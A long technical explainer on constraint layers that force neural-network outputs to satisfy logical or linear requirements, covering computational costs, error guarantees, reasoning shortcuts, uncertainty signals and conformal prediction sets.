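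One fixed set of requirements thus contains every satisfiability problem of that size, and which one the layer must solve is not known until the raw output arrives. Complexity theorists consider it almost as unlikely as P = NP that a small, quick layer exists for every *n*, because such layers would solve all of these problems.

### One-to-one assignments and the permanent

Suppose a car's software must match *n* vehicles in one video frame one-to-one with *n* boxes in the next. There are *n*! possible assignments, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 vehicles, but it is easy to find one that uses only plausible pairs, and also easy to find the best-scoring one. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes the discovery that the first task is easy as one of the great early discoveries about algorithms, and reports a new proof that many processors working in parallel can do that task in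 time polynomial in log *n*.

SPL has to add up the probabilities of all the assignments. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the network's probability that vehicle *i* matches box *j*, with the pairs independent, and let *w*ᵢⱼ = *p*ᵢⱼ/(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ) be the odds. An assignment's raw probability is the product of *p*ᵢⱼ over the pairs it uses and 1 − *p*ᵢⱼ over those it doesn't. Taking the product of 1 − *p*ᵢⱼ over all pairs outside the sum leaves only the odds of the pairs used, so

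*Z* = (product of all 1 − *p*ᵢⱼ) × perm(*W*).

Here perm(*W*) is the permanent of the matrix of odds. As Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains, the permanent multiplies one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and adds up the products for all such choices. For two vehicles it is *w*₁₁*w*₂₂ + *w*₁₂*w*₂₁. If all four probabilities are 0.5, the odds are all 1, the permanent is 2 and *Z* is 2/16, because two of the 16 labellings are assignments.

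Conversely, any matrix of non-negative numbers can serve as the odds, so a quick way to compute *Z* would give a quick way to compute permanents. Gil (2026) notes in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* that computing the permanent is #P-complete even for matrices of ones and zeros, which arise here when *p* is 0.5 for some pairs and 0 for the rest.

Jerrum and Snir proved in 1982 that a circuit for the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix needs at least *n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) multiplications if it only adds and multiplies non-negative numbers. That is about 10 million for 20 vehicles and 22 trillion for 40. The bound applies to SPL's constraint circuits for one-to-one assignments because they contain no subtraction, and replacing each "on" indicator with the pair's odds and each "off" indicator with 1 turns them into circuits for the permanent. No compiler can therefore produce a small constraint circuit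 for these assignments.

The 1982 bound doesn't rule out a small circuit that uses subtraction. Subtraction can help enormously. The determinant has the same products as the permanent, with minus signs on half of them, and small circuits can compute it. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 rule out such a circuit for the permanent. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the minimum size of a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications as exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) from Anthropic's proof and exp(*c*(log *n*)^(5/4)) from OpenAI's, for some constant *c* > 0. Both bounds grow faster than every fixed power of *n*, so no polynomial-size circuit computes the permanent.

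The new bounds are still far below exponential, while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so they don't rule out a much smaller circuit. They also apply only to circuits that add, subtract and multiply. Gil points out that a program working on the individual bits of its input might do better, though nobody knows how. The bounds don't rule out approximation either. Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda showed in 2004 that a randomised algorithm can quickly estimate the permanent of a non-negative matrix to any chosen relative accuracy. A layer that samples assignments this way gets the probabilities slightly wrong, but it always returns an assignment.

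### When compilation gets too large

Eliminating variables can produce a very large number of limits, even where finding a compliant output is easy. Eliminating one variable with ten lower and ten upper limits gives 100 new limits, one for each pair. If half of those are lower limits on the next variable and half are upper limits, eliminating it gives 2,500, and another round with an even split gives 1,562,500. Most of the new limits follow from others, and a program that discards these keeps far fewer, but the number can still grow exponentially.

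The order of the variables strongly affects compilation time. If "moving" appears in ten clauses and "not moving" in ten others, eliminating that variable can produce 100 longer clauses. CCN+ eliminates labels from the end of its order, so putting "moving" near the beginning usually avoids this. But the order also determines which label is kept when two conflict, so the order that compiles fastest may give worse repairs.

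For some requirements, no order helps. Suppose 11 cars must each have one of 10 parking spaces, and no two cars may share. This is obviously impossible, but Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the method of combining clauses that CCN+'s compile phase resembles, needs exponentially many steps in the number of cars to derive the contradiction.

A compiler can also stop early and use its partial results. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) describes a method by Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen that does this with two circuits. One adds up the probabilities of the allowed labellings found so far, which gives a lower bound on *Z*. The other subtracts the probabilities of the forbidden labellings found so far from 1, which gives an upper bound.

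Training on the lower bound alone can push scores in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with "cat", "dog" and "animal", the raw probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, and *Z* is 0.66. The derivative of *Z* with respect to the cat probability is −0.4, because a cat without an animal is forbidden. Suppose the search has found only one allowed labelling, "cat, animal, no dog". The lower-bound circuit is then the product 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24, whose derivative is +0.4. A loss that rewards compliance would therefore raise the cat score when it should lower it.

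Now suppose the search has also found that "cat" without "animal" is forbidden, so the upper bound is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Since *Z* changes linearly with the cat probability, its derivative with respect to that probability is the value of *Z* when a cat is certain minus its value when a cat is ruled out. The bounds put the first value between 0.4 and 0.5 and the second between 0 and 1, so the derivative lies between −0.6 and 0.5. This range doesn't yet settle the derivative's sign, but its width shows how much uncertainty the search still has to remove.

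Dierckx and colleagues tested the method on Bayesian networks, which describe how probabilities depend on one another, but not yet on neural networks. Using both the lower-bound and upper-bound circuits took almost no extra time and gave more stable results than using one, although a single circuit sometimes generalised better. The choice of circuit would matter more inside a constraint layer. Multiplying by the lower-bound circuit keeps every prediction compliant, but the layer can then never predict an allowed labelling that the search missed. With the upper-bound circuit, the layer could return forbidden labellings.

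Layers that skip compilation need extra computation at every prediction instead. For *m* requirements and *n* outputs, Goertzen and colleagues calculate that one step of HardNet++ takes time proportional to *p*³ + *mnp*, where *p* is the smaller of *m* and *n*. Doubling both numbers makes each step take about eight times as long, and adding requirements can also increase the number of steps. Training repeats this work for every example. In *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Universal Approximation Guarantees*, Min and Azizan (2024) trained networks to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables. Training took 36 seconds for the plain network, 189 for HardNet and 620 for DC3, which corrects its outputs in many steps.

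### Projection onto a convex set can't increase the total error

Enforcement is sometimes certain to help. Let *z* be the raw output, *t* the correct one and *p* the projection of *z* onto a closed convex set that contains *t*. Moving from *p* a fraction *s* of the way towards *t* gives a point whose squared distance from *z* is

‖*z* − *p*‖² − 2*s*(*z* − *p*)·(*t* − *p*) + *s*²‖*t* − *p*‖².

The set is convex, so it contains this point, and no point in the set is closer to *z* than *p* is. If (*z* − *p*)·(*t* − *p*) were positive, a small enough *s* would make the expression less than ‖*z* − *p*‖², a contradiction. It is therefore zero or negative, and

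‖*z* − *t*‖² = ‖*z* − *p*‖² + ‖*p* − *t*‖² − 2(*z* − *p*)·(*t* − *p*) ≥ ‖*z* − *p*‖² + ‖*p* − *t*‖².

The squared error thus falls by at least the squared distance that the layer moves the output. Min and Azizan use the triangle between the three points to show only that the error never rises. In the haemoglobin example, if the correct maximum and minimum are 13.5 and 12, projecting (12, 14) to (13, 13) reduces the squared error from 6.25 to 1.25.

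The theorem covers the total error, so a single output can still get worse. If the correct values were 12 and 11, the raw maximum of 12 was exactly right, and projection moves it to 13. The theorem also applies only when the output moves to the nearest point that meets the limits. HardNet doesn't change quantities that already meet their limits, so when the minimum must also be at least 5, it keeps the minimum at 14 and turns (12, 14) into (14, 14). If both correct values are 12, this raises the error from 2 to 2.83, whereas projection lowers it to 1.41. Min and Azizan prove that HardNet can multiply the error by at most a constant that depends on the limits, about 3.6 here.

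SPL has a similar guarantee for probabilities. If the correct labelling is allowed, dividing by *Z* never lowers its probability, because *Z* is at most 1. Renormalising also keeps the allowed labellings in the same order, so if the correct one was the most probable before, it still is.

### Two ways that enforcement does harm

The theorem fails if the allowed set isn't convex. For example, the machine may run only at speeds from 1 to 3 or from 6 to 8. If the correct speed is 3 and the network predicts 4.6, the nearest allowed speed is 6, so the repair raises the error from 1.6 to 3. The repair can at most double the error, because the nearest allowed point is never further from the raw output than the correct point is.

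Enforcement can also reduce accuracy under a different measure of error. As with the knee image, the hierarchy layer C-HMCNN can turn one wrong label into two. If "stomach" wrongly scores 0.9 and its parent, "gastrointestinal system", correctly scores 0.1, the layer raises the parent's score to 0.9.

This layer doesn't project, but projection can cause the same problem. The set where the parent scores at least as high as the child is convex and contains the correct scores, (0, 0). If the raw scores are 0.95 for the child and 0.15 for the parent, projection gives both labels 0.55. The squared error falls from 0.925 to 0.605, as the theorem guarantees, but the number of wrong labels again rises from one to two. Whether enforcement improves accuracy can therefore depend on the measure used.

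### Lost gradients

Training through a layer can also stall. Suppose the second of two outputs must be at most 0.9, the correct output is (−0.5, 0.5) and the raw output is (−0.5, 1.5). The layer returns (−0.5, 0.9). Lowering the second output would reduce the loss, but a slightly lower raw value such as 1.4 still gives 0.9, so the gradient is zero and training does not lower the raw value.

HardNet's gradient vanishes whenever the change that would reduce the loss points straight across the boundaries the raw output has crossed. If there are as many limits as outputs and the raw output breaks all of them, the gradient vanishes whatever the direction of that change. Min and Azizan trained a small network with the limit of 0.9 on one example, and it got stuck in this way. Adding a second example solved the problem because the two examples shared the same weights. Making the training steps ten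 times as large also solved it. They consider such cases rare in practice. As a precaution, they suggest first training with a penalty and without the layer, so that most raw outputs already comply when the layer is added.

Schneider and Kuhn trace the problem to layers that send many raw outputs to the same point, as orthogonal projection and RAYEN do. Their soft-radial layer avoids this, so no gradient direction is lost completely. The gradient can still become very small for raw outputs far outside the allowed set, which the layer maps close together near the boundary.

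The soft-radial layer also can't return a point on the boundary. The best answer often lies there, because a constraint that affects the answer usually does so by stopping the output from going further. Schneider and Kuhn bound the resulting increase in loss. For example, suppose the best answer lies 10 units from the anchor, moving the output by one unit changes the loss by at most 1, and the raw output can grow until the layer covers 99% of the distance to the boundary. The layer can then come within 0.1 units of the best answer, with a loss at most 0.1 above the minimum.

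### What universal approximation establishes

Min and Azizan prove universal-approximation theorems for HardNet and for projection onto convex sets. In both cases, the networks can approximate, as closely as desired, any function of a certain kind that satisfies the requirements. The second result follows almost immediately from the projection theorem. Ordinary networks can approximate the target function, and projecting their outputs never increases the error, so the projected networks can approximate it too.

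The same argument works for any layer that leaves compliant outputs unchanged and multiplies small errors by at most a constant. Min and Azizan's comparison lists RAYEN as "unknown" on this point, more because a proof is missing than because RAYEN is weak. Schneider and Kuhn show that RAYEN's ray map magnifies small changes by at most a constant within any bounded region, which is enough for continuous targets. Zhao and colleagues prove a theorem for CAffNet, which accepts any number of linear limits. Goertzen and colleagues prove one for HardNet++ with any fixed number of steps, even though its outputs may not yet comply after those steps. Under stronger conditions, they also show that the same network size is enough for a given accuracy regardless of the number of steps.

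These theorems rule out a layer that meets the requirements by always returning the same compliant value, which would be useless. But they prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, how many examples it would need, or that the result beats an ordinary network. A layer can satisfy the theorem and still train badly because its gradients vanish.

### When training through the layer pays off

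Enforcing requirements helps accuracy most where training data are scarce or missing. Min and Azizan fitted a curve on the range from −2 to 2, using 50 training points between −1.2 and 1.2. HardNet's mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for one with a penalty. When the training points covered the whole range, HardNet had no advantage, with an error of 0.06 compared with 0.04 for the plain network and 0.05 for the one with a penalty. The limits in this test also supplied much of the answer. At the right-hand end, for example, the true value was −2 and the limit required the network's output to be at most −1.5. DisjunctiveNet's results on blood cells fit the same pattern, as enforcement helped with 12 training cells and hurt with 469.

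Training through the layer has a clear advantage over post-processing when a decision has later consequences. A common safety filter for robots takes the action proposed by an ordinary controller and returns the nearest safe one. This can prevent a collision but can't improve the route, because the correction depends only on the current moment. A network trained with the layer in place can learn from a score for the whole journey, where lower is better. Min and Azizan tested this on a simulated wheeled robot with two obstacles. HardNet averaged 519 and broke no safety limit. A network trained with a penalty averaged 480 and a plain network 422, but both broke the limits, so obeying them raised the score by at least 8% here.

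Other evidence is mixed. Training through the layer improved most generators of synthetic tables, while adding the layer after training barely changed their usefulness. Training through the layer made almost no difference for Casper's shortest paths or for the aircraft advisories, and C-HMCNN's ablation gave conflicting results for the layer without its special loss. Adding the layer after training is probably enough when the repair finds a good compliant output. Training through it matters more when the repair is crude, or when the layer can do part of the network's task.

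Most of these figures come from the layers' designers, who also chose the tasks. Comparisons by others have been less favorable. Stoimchev and colleagues found C-HMCNN less accurate than a network that did not use the hierarchy, though they scored only the lowest labels. In Schneider and Kuhn's portfolio test, orthogonal projection and HardNet did clearly worse than a network without the 25% limit. The soft-radial layer did better than that network, so the loss came from the choice of layer rather than the limit.

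### Costs by type of requirement

In this table, *m* is the number of requirements and *n* the number of outputs. The guarantees leave rounding errors aside.

| Requirements | Method | Guarantee | Work before use | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label hierarchy | C-HMCNN | Exact | A table of descendants | One maximum per class |
| Any clauses | CCN+ | Exact | Elimination, exponential at worst | One pass through the compiled rules |
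| Any clauses | SPL | Exact for the most probable labelling | A circuit, exponential at worst | Proportional to the circuit's size, or to the product of two sizes |
| Fixed linear limits | Variable-by-variable repair | Exact | Elimination, exponential at worst | One pass through the compiled limits |
| Input-dependent linear limits, full row rank | HardNet | Exact | None | One formula, at most cubic in *m* and *n* |
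| Input-dependent linear limits, any number | CAffNet | Exact | None | Up to 2ᵐ − 1 candidates |
| Many convex limits | Πnet | Inequalities within a tolerance | Little | Many cheap passes |
| Fixed linear limits with "or" | DRL | Exact | Elimination, very large at worst | One pass through the compiled clauses |
| Input-dependent linear limits with "or" | DisjunctiveNet | Exact if the solver returns a corner | None | Up to 2ᵏ combinations for *k* active two-way rules |
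| Curved limits | HardNet++ | Within a tolerance, under conditions | None | Many steps, each at most cubic in *m* and *n* |
| Safe actions | Worst-case action shield | Exact if the model includes every outcome | A backward calculation over all states | One lookup |
| Text that follows a grammar | Token mask | Exact if the text is finished | Preparing the grammar | One mask per token |

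## What can a fully compliant prediction still get wrong?

In the driving dataset ROAD-R, 4,985,868 of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations satisfy all 243 requirements. At most one of them is correct for a given box, so a prediction can satisfy every requirement and still be wrong. The requirements help a great deal, because they reduce the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify a combination from 41 to about 22, but those 22 still depend on the network. For the same reason, the semantic probabilistic layer produced a valid path on every Warcraft map but missed the path with the lowest total weight on more than a fifth of them.

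### Satisfying a rule without learning it

A network can satisfy an "if … then" rule by never predicting its "if" part, as one penalty-trained network did by scoring "cat" low even for cats. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested this with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from all the sixes in the training data and instead supplied the rule that if an image turned upside down shows a 9, the original shows a 6. The training data still had labelled nines, so the rule should have been enough to teach the network to identify sixes.

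When a network classifies an upside-down six as a nine but doesn't classify the original as a six, training can remove the contradiction either by raising the score for "6" on the original or by lowering the score for "9" on the rotated image. The table shows how several methods classified unseen sixes.

| Method | Upside-down six classified as 9 | Six classified as 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 67.0% | 0.0% |
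| Semantic loss | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepStochLog | 65.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 22.3% | 92.3% |

The network trained with the semantic loss satisfied the rule on every six but recognised none of them. Only the last two methods learned to recognise sixes, and they did worse on a second collection of handwriting, where they recognised 56.6% and 42.4% of the sixes.

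None of these methods is a constraint layer, but adding one that leaves compliant outputs unchanged wouldn't have helped. If the network never predicts "9" for a rotated six, its raw outputs already comply, so the layer wouldn't change them. A violation rate of zero can't reveal this problem. A better check is to compare how often the "if" part of each rule is true in the predictions with how often it is true in the data.

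### Attacks and unfamiliar inputs

A constraint layer limits which outputs an attacker can produce, but it doesn't stop the attacker from changing one allowed output into another. Suppose a network scores a traffic light 0.7 for red and 0.2 for green, and a small change to the image reverses the two scores. The prediction changes from red to green, and both predictions meet the requirements.

The layer can make the attack easier. If green comes last in CCN+'s label order, it is the default colour, so an attacker only has to push red's score below 0.5, without raising green's. Without the layer, the same attack would produce a light with no colour, which the car's software could at least treat as a fault. Protection against small changes to the image has to come from something else, such as a bound on how fast the network's scores can change.

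Unfamiliar inputs cause a similar problem, because deep networks tend to assign them to a known class with high confidence (*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, 2019). If the medical classifier gives "stomach" a score of 0.8 for a photograph of a garden hose, the hierarchy layer only ensures that "gastrointestinal system" is also predicted.

### Right actions from wrong concepts

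Comparing the predictions with the correct labels reveals all these errors, but it can miss a reasoning shortcut. Reasoning shortcuts arise in systems where a network first predicts intermediate concepts and a fixed layer then derives the final label from them. For example, the network might predict whether a camera image shows a pedestrian and whether it shows a red light, and the layer might apply the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, otherwise go". Annotating every concept is expensive, so training often uses only the correct action as the label.

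*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a neuro-symbolic system predicts accurate, compliant labels but gives the concepts the wrong meanings. The paper's main example is a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights. This table shows a network that swaps the two completely.

| On the road | Predicted concepts | Action | Correct action |
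|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

The action is always right and always follows from the predicted concepts, so neither accuracy nor the violation rate reveals the swap. Training can't correct the swap either, because the loss is as low as it would be with the right concepts. A programmer named one of the network's outputs "pedestrian", but nothing in the training data connects that output to pedestrians.

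The swap is one of many possibilities. Three of the four situations call for stopping, and the network can assign each of them any of the three concept combinations that lead to "stop". That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every action right, and 26 of them are shortcuts. The count follows from a general formula in the paper, which assumes the network is flexible enough to learn any of these assignments. Collecting more images wouldn't reduce the number, since the table already includes every possible situation.

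A shortcut does no harm if only the action matters, but it can cause harm when the concepts are used for something else. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the same network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the network predicts "red light, no pedestrian", and the ambulance drives on, which complies with the new rule given the predicted concepts.

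Explanations also become misleading, since the explanation for the car's stop would be a red light even when there is only a pedestrian in the road. A verifier could also prove that the ambulance never moves while the "pedestrian" output is on, but because that output detects red lights, the proof would not show that the ambulance stops for pedestrians.

### Why symmetric requirements allow shortcuts

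Pedestrians and red lights can trade places because the rule treats them alike. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace shortcuts to such symmetries and work through an example with digits. A network can tell images of 0, 1, 2 and 3 apart but has to learn which number each kind of image stands for. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the numbers it assigns to the four kinds, using each number once. The only requirements are

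*a* + *d* = 3 and *b* + *c* = 3.

Two pairs of numbers add up to 3: 0 with 3, and 1 with 2. Either pair can go with either equation, and the numbers in each pair can go in either order. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments that satisfy the requirements, and seven of them are shortcuts. Giving the network the value *b* = 1 also fixes *c* at 2, which leaves two assignments, with *a* and *d* as 0 and 3 or 3 and 0. Adding the value *a* = 0 fixes *d* at 3.

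In this example, the two equations have no variables in common, so each can be rearranged separately. Linking all the variables doesn't always rule out shortcuts. Suppose three kinds of image stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each number must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The correct assignment, (0, 1, 2), satisfies this, but so do the shortcuts (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping any two numbers breaks the requirements, so a designer who checked only for swaps would miss both shortcuts.

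Deciding whether requirements leave only the intended meaning is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a set of clauses has no solution. In practice, a solver needed at most about half a second for each of eight benchmark tasks, although it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts (unintended meanings that also satisfy the requirements). It reached that limit on BDD-OIA, a driving task with 21 concept outputs. Removing the shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time took 21 fixes, as many as there are outputs. The solver had only a few made-up examples for this task, so real training data might rule out more of the shortcuts.

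### How far concept accuracy can fall behind

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of accuracy for DeepProbLog, a system that never predicts a label its concepts rule out. One of the four tasks, MNIST-EvenOdd, is to add two handwritten digits, with training pairs chosen to encourage shortcuts. For the other three tasks, the networks were trained on the correct concepts as well as the labels.

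| Task | Concept labels in training | Final label correct | All concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums (MNIST-EvenOdd) | No | 72% | 13% |
| Chest X-rays | Yes | 72% | 47% |
| Photographs of objects | Yes | 80% | 43% |
| Restaurant reviews | Yes | 58% | 18% |

On the digit task, the predicted sum was right more than five times as often as both digits were, and it always matched the predicted digits. As the other rows show, a difference between the columns doesn't prove that the network took a shortcut, because getting every concept right is harder than getting one label right, and ordinary mistakes can cancel out. But 13% is very low for getting both digits right. A network that read each digit correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get both right 81% of the time.

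### Removing shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues identify four things that determine how many shortcuts a task has: the requirements, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the loss, and the range of functions the network can learn. A remedy can target any of them.

Variety in the training data matters more than quantity. If the only sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every such shortcut, because 5 + 5 = 10 holds only if the network reads 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine 4, 3 and 2.

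Takemura and Inoue tested this. They started with four sums (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4), which determine 0 and 1 but leave three possible readings of the other digits. Their method and the older NeurASP both recognised 41.1% of digits. Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the test images, so both methods had probably learned those two digits and misread the rest. Adding 0 + 2 leaves only the correct reading. NeurASP's accuracy then rose to 97.4%, but Takemura and Inoue's method reached only 68.3% and needed two more sums to reach 99.5%. Training can therefore miss the correct solution even when the requirements rule out every other one.

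DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% throughout. A reasoning shortcut can't explain this score, because the network must read 0 correctly to get 0 + 0 = 0 right, and zeros alone make up about 19% of the images. Something else must have gone wrong in its training or testing.

Extra requirements can also break a symmetry. In the driving example, a rule that a light can't be red and green at once helps separate red lights from pedestrians, provided the data include pedestrians at green lights. Another option is to train the network on several tasks that share the same concepts. Predicting both the sum and the product of the digits in 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 still allows a wrong reading, because a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 gets the same sums and products. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly write that these two tasks leave only the correct reading. Also training the network to predict whether the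 first digit is larger would rule out the swap.

The most direct remedy is to add concept labels to the loss. In the worst case, this requires labels for every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could learn the labelled combinations and misclassify the others. Another version needs fewer labels. It labels a few typical examples of each concept and trains the network to place new images near the examples of the right concept. The network can also be trained to reconstruct the image from its concepts. This prevents it from using one concept for two different digits, but not from swapping the concepts of two digits.

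Designing the network to process each digit separately can also help, because it then can't mix up the first digit with the second. This is harder with street scenes, where a program first has to find the separate objects.

These remedies work much better on digit tasks than on traffic scenes. According to the survey's summary of published tests, none of the four remedies tried on BDD-OIA, including concept labels, removed every shortcut.

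When shortcuts remain, a system can still indicate which concepts are unreliable. BEARS trains several networks to get the final labels right, with training that favors different concept predictions. One network might swap pedestrians and red lights while another doesn't, so their average is uncertain about both. The networks agree on green lights if the task determines that concept. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten networks are enough. A person can then label the uncertain concepts first, so each label is more useful.

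### When constraint layers are at risk

Marconato and colleagues think shortcuts plausibly affect layers such as C-HMCNN and CCN+ as well. The severity of the risk depends mainly on the training labels. ROAD-R labels every box, so a detector that swapped pedestrians and traffic lights would have a high loss. The hierarchy datasets also give the correct value of every class. These networks make many mistakes, but comparing their predictions with the labels reveals those mistakes.

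The risk of a compliant but wrong prediction is high if a designer adds a "pedestrian" output for use in a rule, then trains the system only on whether the car accelerated. The risk also exists if the labels come from an automatic system that makes mistakes. Before relying on such an output, someone should check it against a few hundred hand-labelled images, including unusual combinations such as a pedestrian at a green light.

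### Does the layer remove a useful warning?

If a network scores both red and green above the threshold for the same traffic light, something is probably wrong, such as glare on the camera. Once the layer switches one off, the prediction looks like any other. Critics could argue that leaving the contradiction visible would be safer.

Softmax, the standard final step of a classifier, provides some evidence for this. It is a simple constraint layer, since it turns arbitrary scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, but it discards information. For example, the scores 5 and 3 become 88% and 12%, and so do −5 and −7, although the second pair may mean that the input fits neither class. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) found that the scores before softmax helped to detect errors, unfamiliar inputs and attacks, even when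 an attack had made the softmax values misleading. The detector had to be trained on examples of the different kinds of failure.

A program can store the raw output and log the size of each correction, measured as the distance between the raw and final outputs or the number of labels that changed. It can then send large corrections to a person or switch to a cautious default.

If the requirements are true, the raw output is wrong by at least the distance the layer moves it, because the layer projects it to the nearest point that meets them. For example, if the layer moves the haemoglobin prediction from (12, 14) to (13, 13), the raw prediction was off by at least 1.41. The final prediction could be exactly right, or it could be far off if the true values are 18 and 6. A correction of zero doesn't show that the raw prediction was right, because a wrong prediction can also meet the requirements.

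Two methods from 2026 build on the idea that violations signal unreliable predictions. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) splits a prediction into a length and a direction. The direction should be a vector of length exactly 1, but the method doesn't enforce this and instead uses the deviation from 1, multiplied by the predicted length, as its measure of uncertainty. *Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2026) does project its predictions, and computes the variance, a measure of uncertainty, as

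adjusted variance = original variance + λ × (size of the correction)².

Both formulas assume that a larger violation means a less reliable prediction. This assumption is reasonable, but it needs testing for each system, especially if the network was trained with the layer in place. Large corrections are normal when C-HMCNN takes a class's score from one of its descendants, or when the semantic probabilistic layer represents that a light could be either red or green. Correction size is probably a better warning of an unreliable prediction when the layer is added only after training.

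Any such test should also include a simpler signal, the highest class probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks, 2016) showed that this probability tends to be lower for wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs than for correct predictions. Logging corrections is worthwhile if it catches errors that this probability misses. Neither signal is likely to catch a reasoning shortcut, because the network can be confident and the layer has nothing to correct.

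### Prediction sets that respect the requirements

Another way to express doubt is to return several answers. Conformal prediction builds a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It uses calibration examples, which have known answers and were not used in training. For each one, the program computes a score that is high if the network gave the correct answer a low probability. With 99 calibration examples, it takes the 90th lowest score as a cutoff. The set for a new input contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its correct answer's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the correct answer is in the set at least 90% of the time.

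Bortolotti and colleagues apply this to concepts and final labels together, in a method called COCOCO. It first builds separate sets for the concepts and the labels, which may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the task is to add two digits. The first digit could be 3 or 5, the second could be 4 or 6, and the set for the sum contains 9 and 10. The four possible pairs add up to 7, 9, 9 and 11. COCOCO keeps only the pairs whose sum is in the label set, (3, 6) and (5, 4), and removes 10 from the label set because no pair adds up to it. One pass is enough because the sum of every remaining pair also remains in the label set.

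The final set misses the correct pair only if the concept set missed it or the label set missed the correct sum. If each happens at most 10% of the time, the final set contains the correct pair at least 80% of the time. The table compares COCOCO with an earlier method that revises only the label set. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the set contains the correct combination of concepts.

| Task | Combinations per set, earlier method | Combinations per set, COCOCO | Coverage, earlier method | Coverage, COCOCO |
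|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | 100.0 | 12.1 | 100% | 90% |
| Chest X-rays | 5.3 | 2.9 | 91% | 83% |
| Photographs of objects | 6.3 | 5.9 | 92% | 84% |
| Restaurant reviews | 75.1 | 53.5 | 90% | 83% |

For the digits, the earlier method returned all 100 possible pairs, which rules nothing out. COCOCO reduced them to about 12. That is still a lot, but it reflects the uncertainty much better than DeepProbLog's single pair, which was right only 13% of the time. A variant lets the user limit the size of the sets instead of choosing the coverage. On the chest X-rays, with at most two labels and five combinations of concepts, the sets contained the correct label 91% of the time and the correct concepts 89%.

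The 80% guarantee requires calibration examples with correct concept labels, so the method still needs annotation, and someone who has these labels could use some of them to train the network instead. The requirements must also be correct and complete, so that the correct concepts always lead to the correct label. In the photographs, two pairs of the ten classes have identical attributes, which lowers the guarantee for labels to 62%, although the actual coverage was 89%.

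The coverage guarantee holds only if new inputs resemble the calibration examples. In heavy snow, a driving system calibrated on clear days could return small, consistent sets that rarely contain the correct answer. Coverage is also an average over all inputs, so the sets can miss most of the difficult cases if they cover nearly all the easy ones.

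## How much of a deployed system does the guarantee cover?

The proof behind a constraint layer shows that the layer's output meets the stated requirements, assuming exact arithmetic. It doesn't cover whether people wrote the right requirements, whether the program that computes the layer introduces rounding errors, or how other software in the deployed system acts on the output. A mistake in any of these can cause harm even if the proof is correct.

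### Where requirements come from

*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) surveyed practitioners internationally and found that project leaders and data scientists handle most of the requirements work. Respondents reported unclear goals, little customer involvement and a poor understanding of the business domain. The people who write a layer's rules may therefore not be the ones who know best whether those rules are true.

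The safest requirements are true by definition. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, give the example of predicting a patient's risk of developing diabetes within each period from one to ten years. Anyone who develops diabetes within five years has also developed it within six, so the predicted risk must never fall as the period gets longer. The team trained separate classifiers for each period on records from UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 people. The neural networks' predictions broke the rule at least once for more than 99% of patients, and logistic regression's did for about 20%. A layer can enforce the rule, which holds for every patient, by raising each period's predicted risk to at least that of the period before.

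Other requirements only describe what has been true so far. The rule that a house in zip code 98004 or 98005 costs more than $400,000 comes from a dataset of sales between May 2014 and May 2015. A fall in prices or a cheap sale between relatives would make it false.

Giunchiglia and colleagues recommend writing requirements before collecting any data, then revisiting them whenever something unexpected happens. They expect some requirements to change and others to conflict, as when a fairness rule lowers accuracy.

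### Checking rules against data

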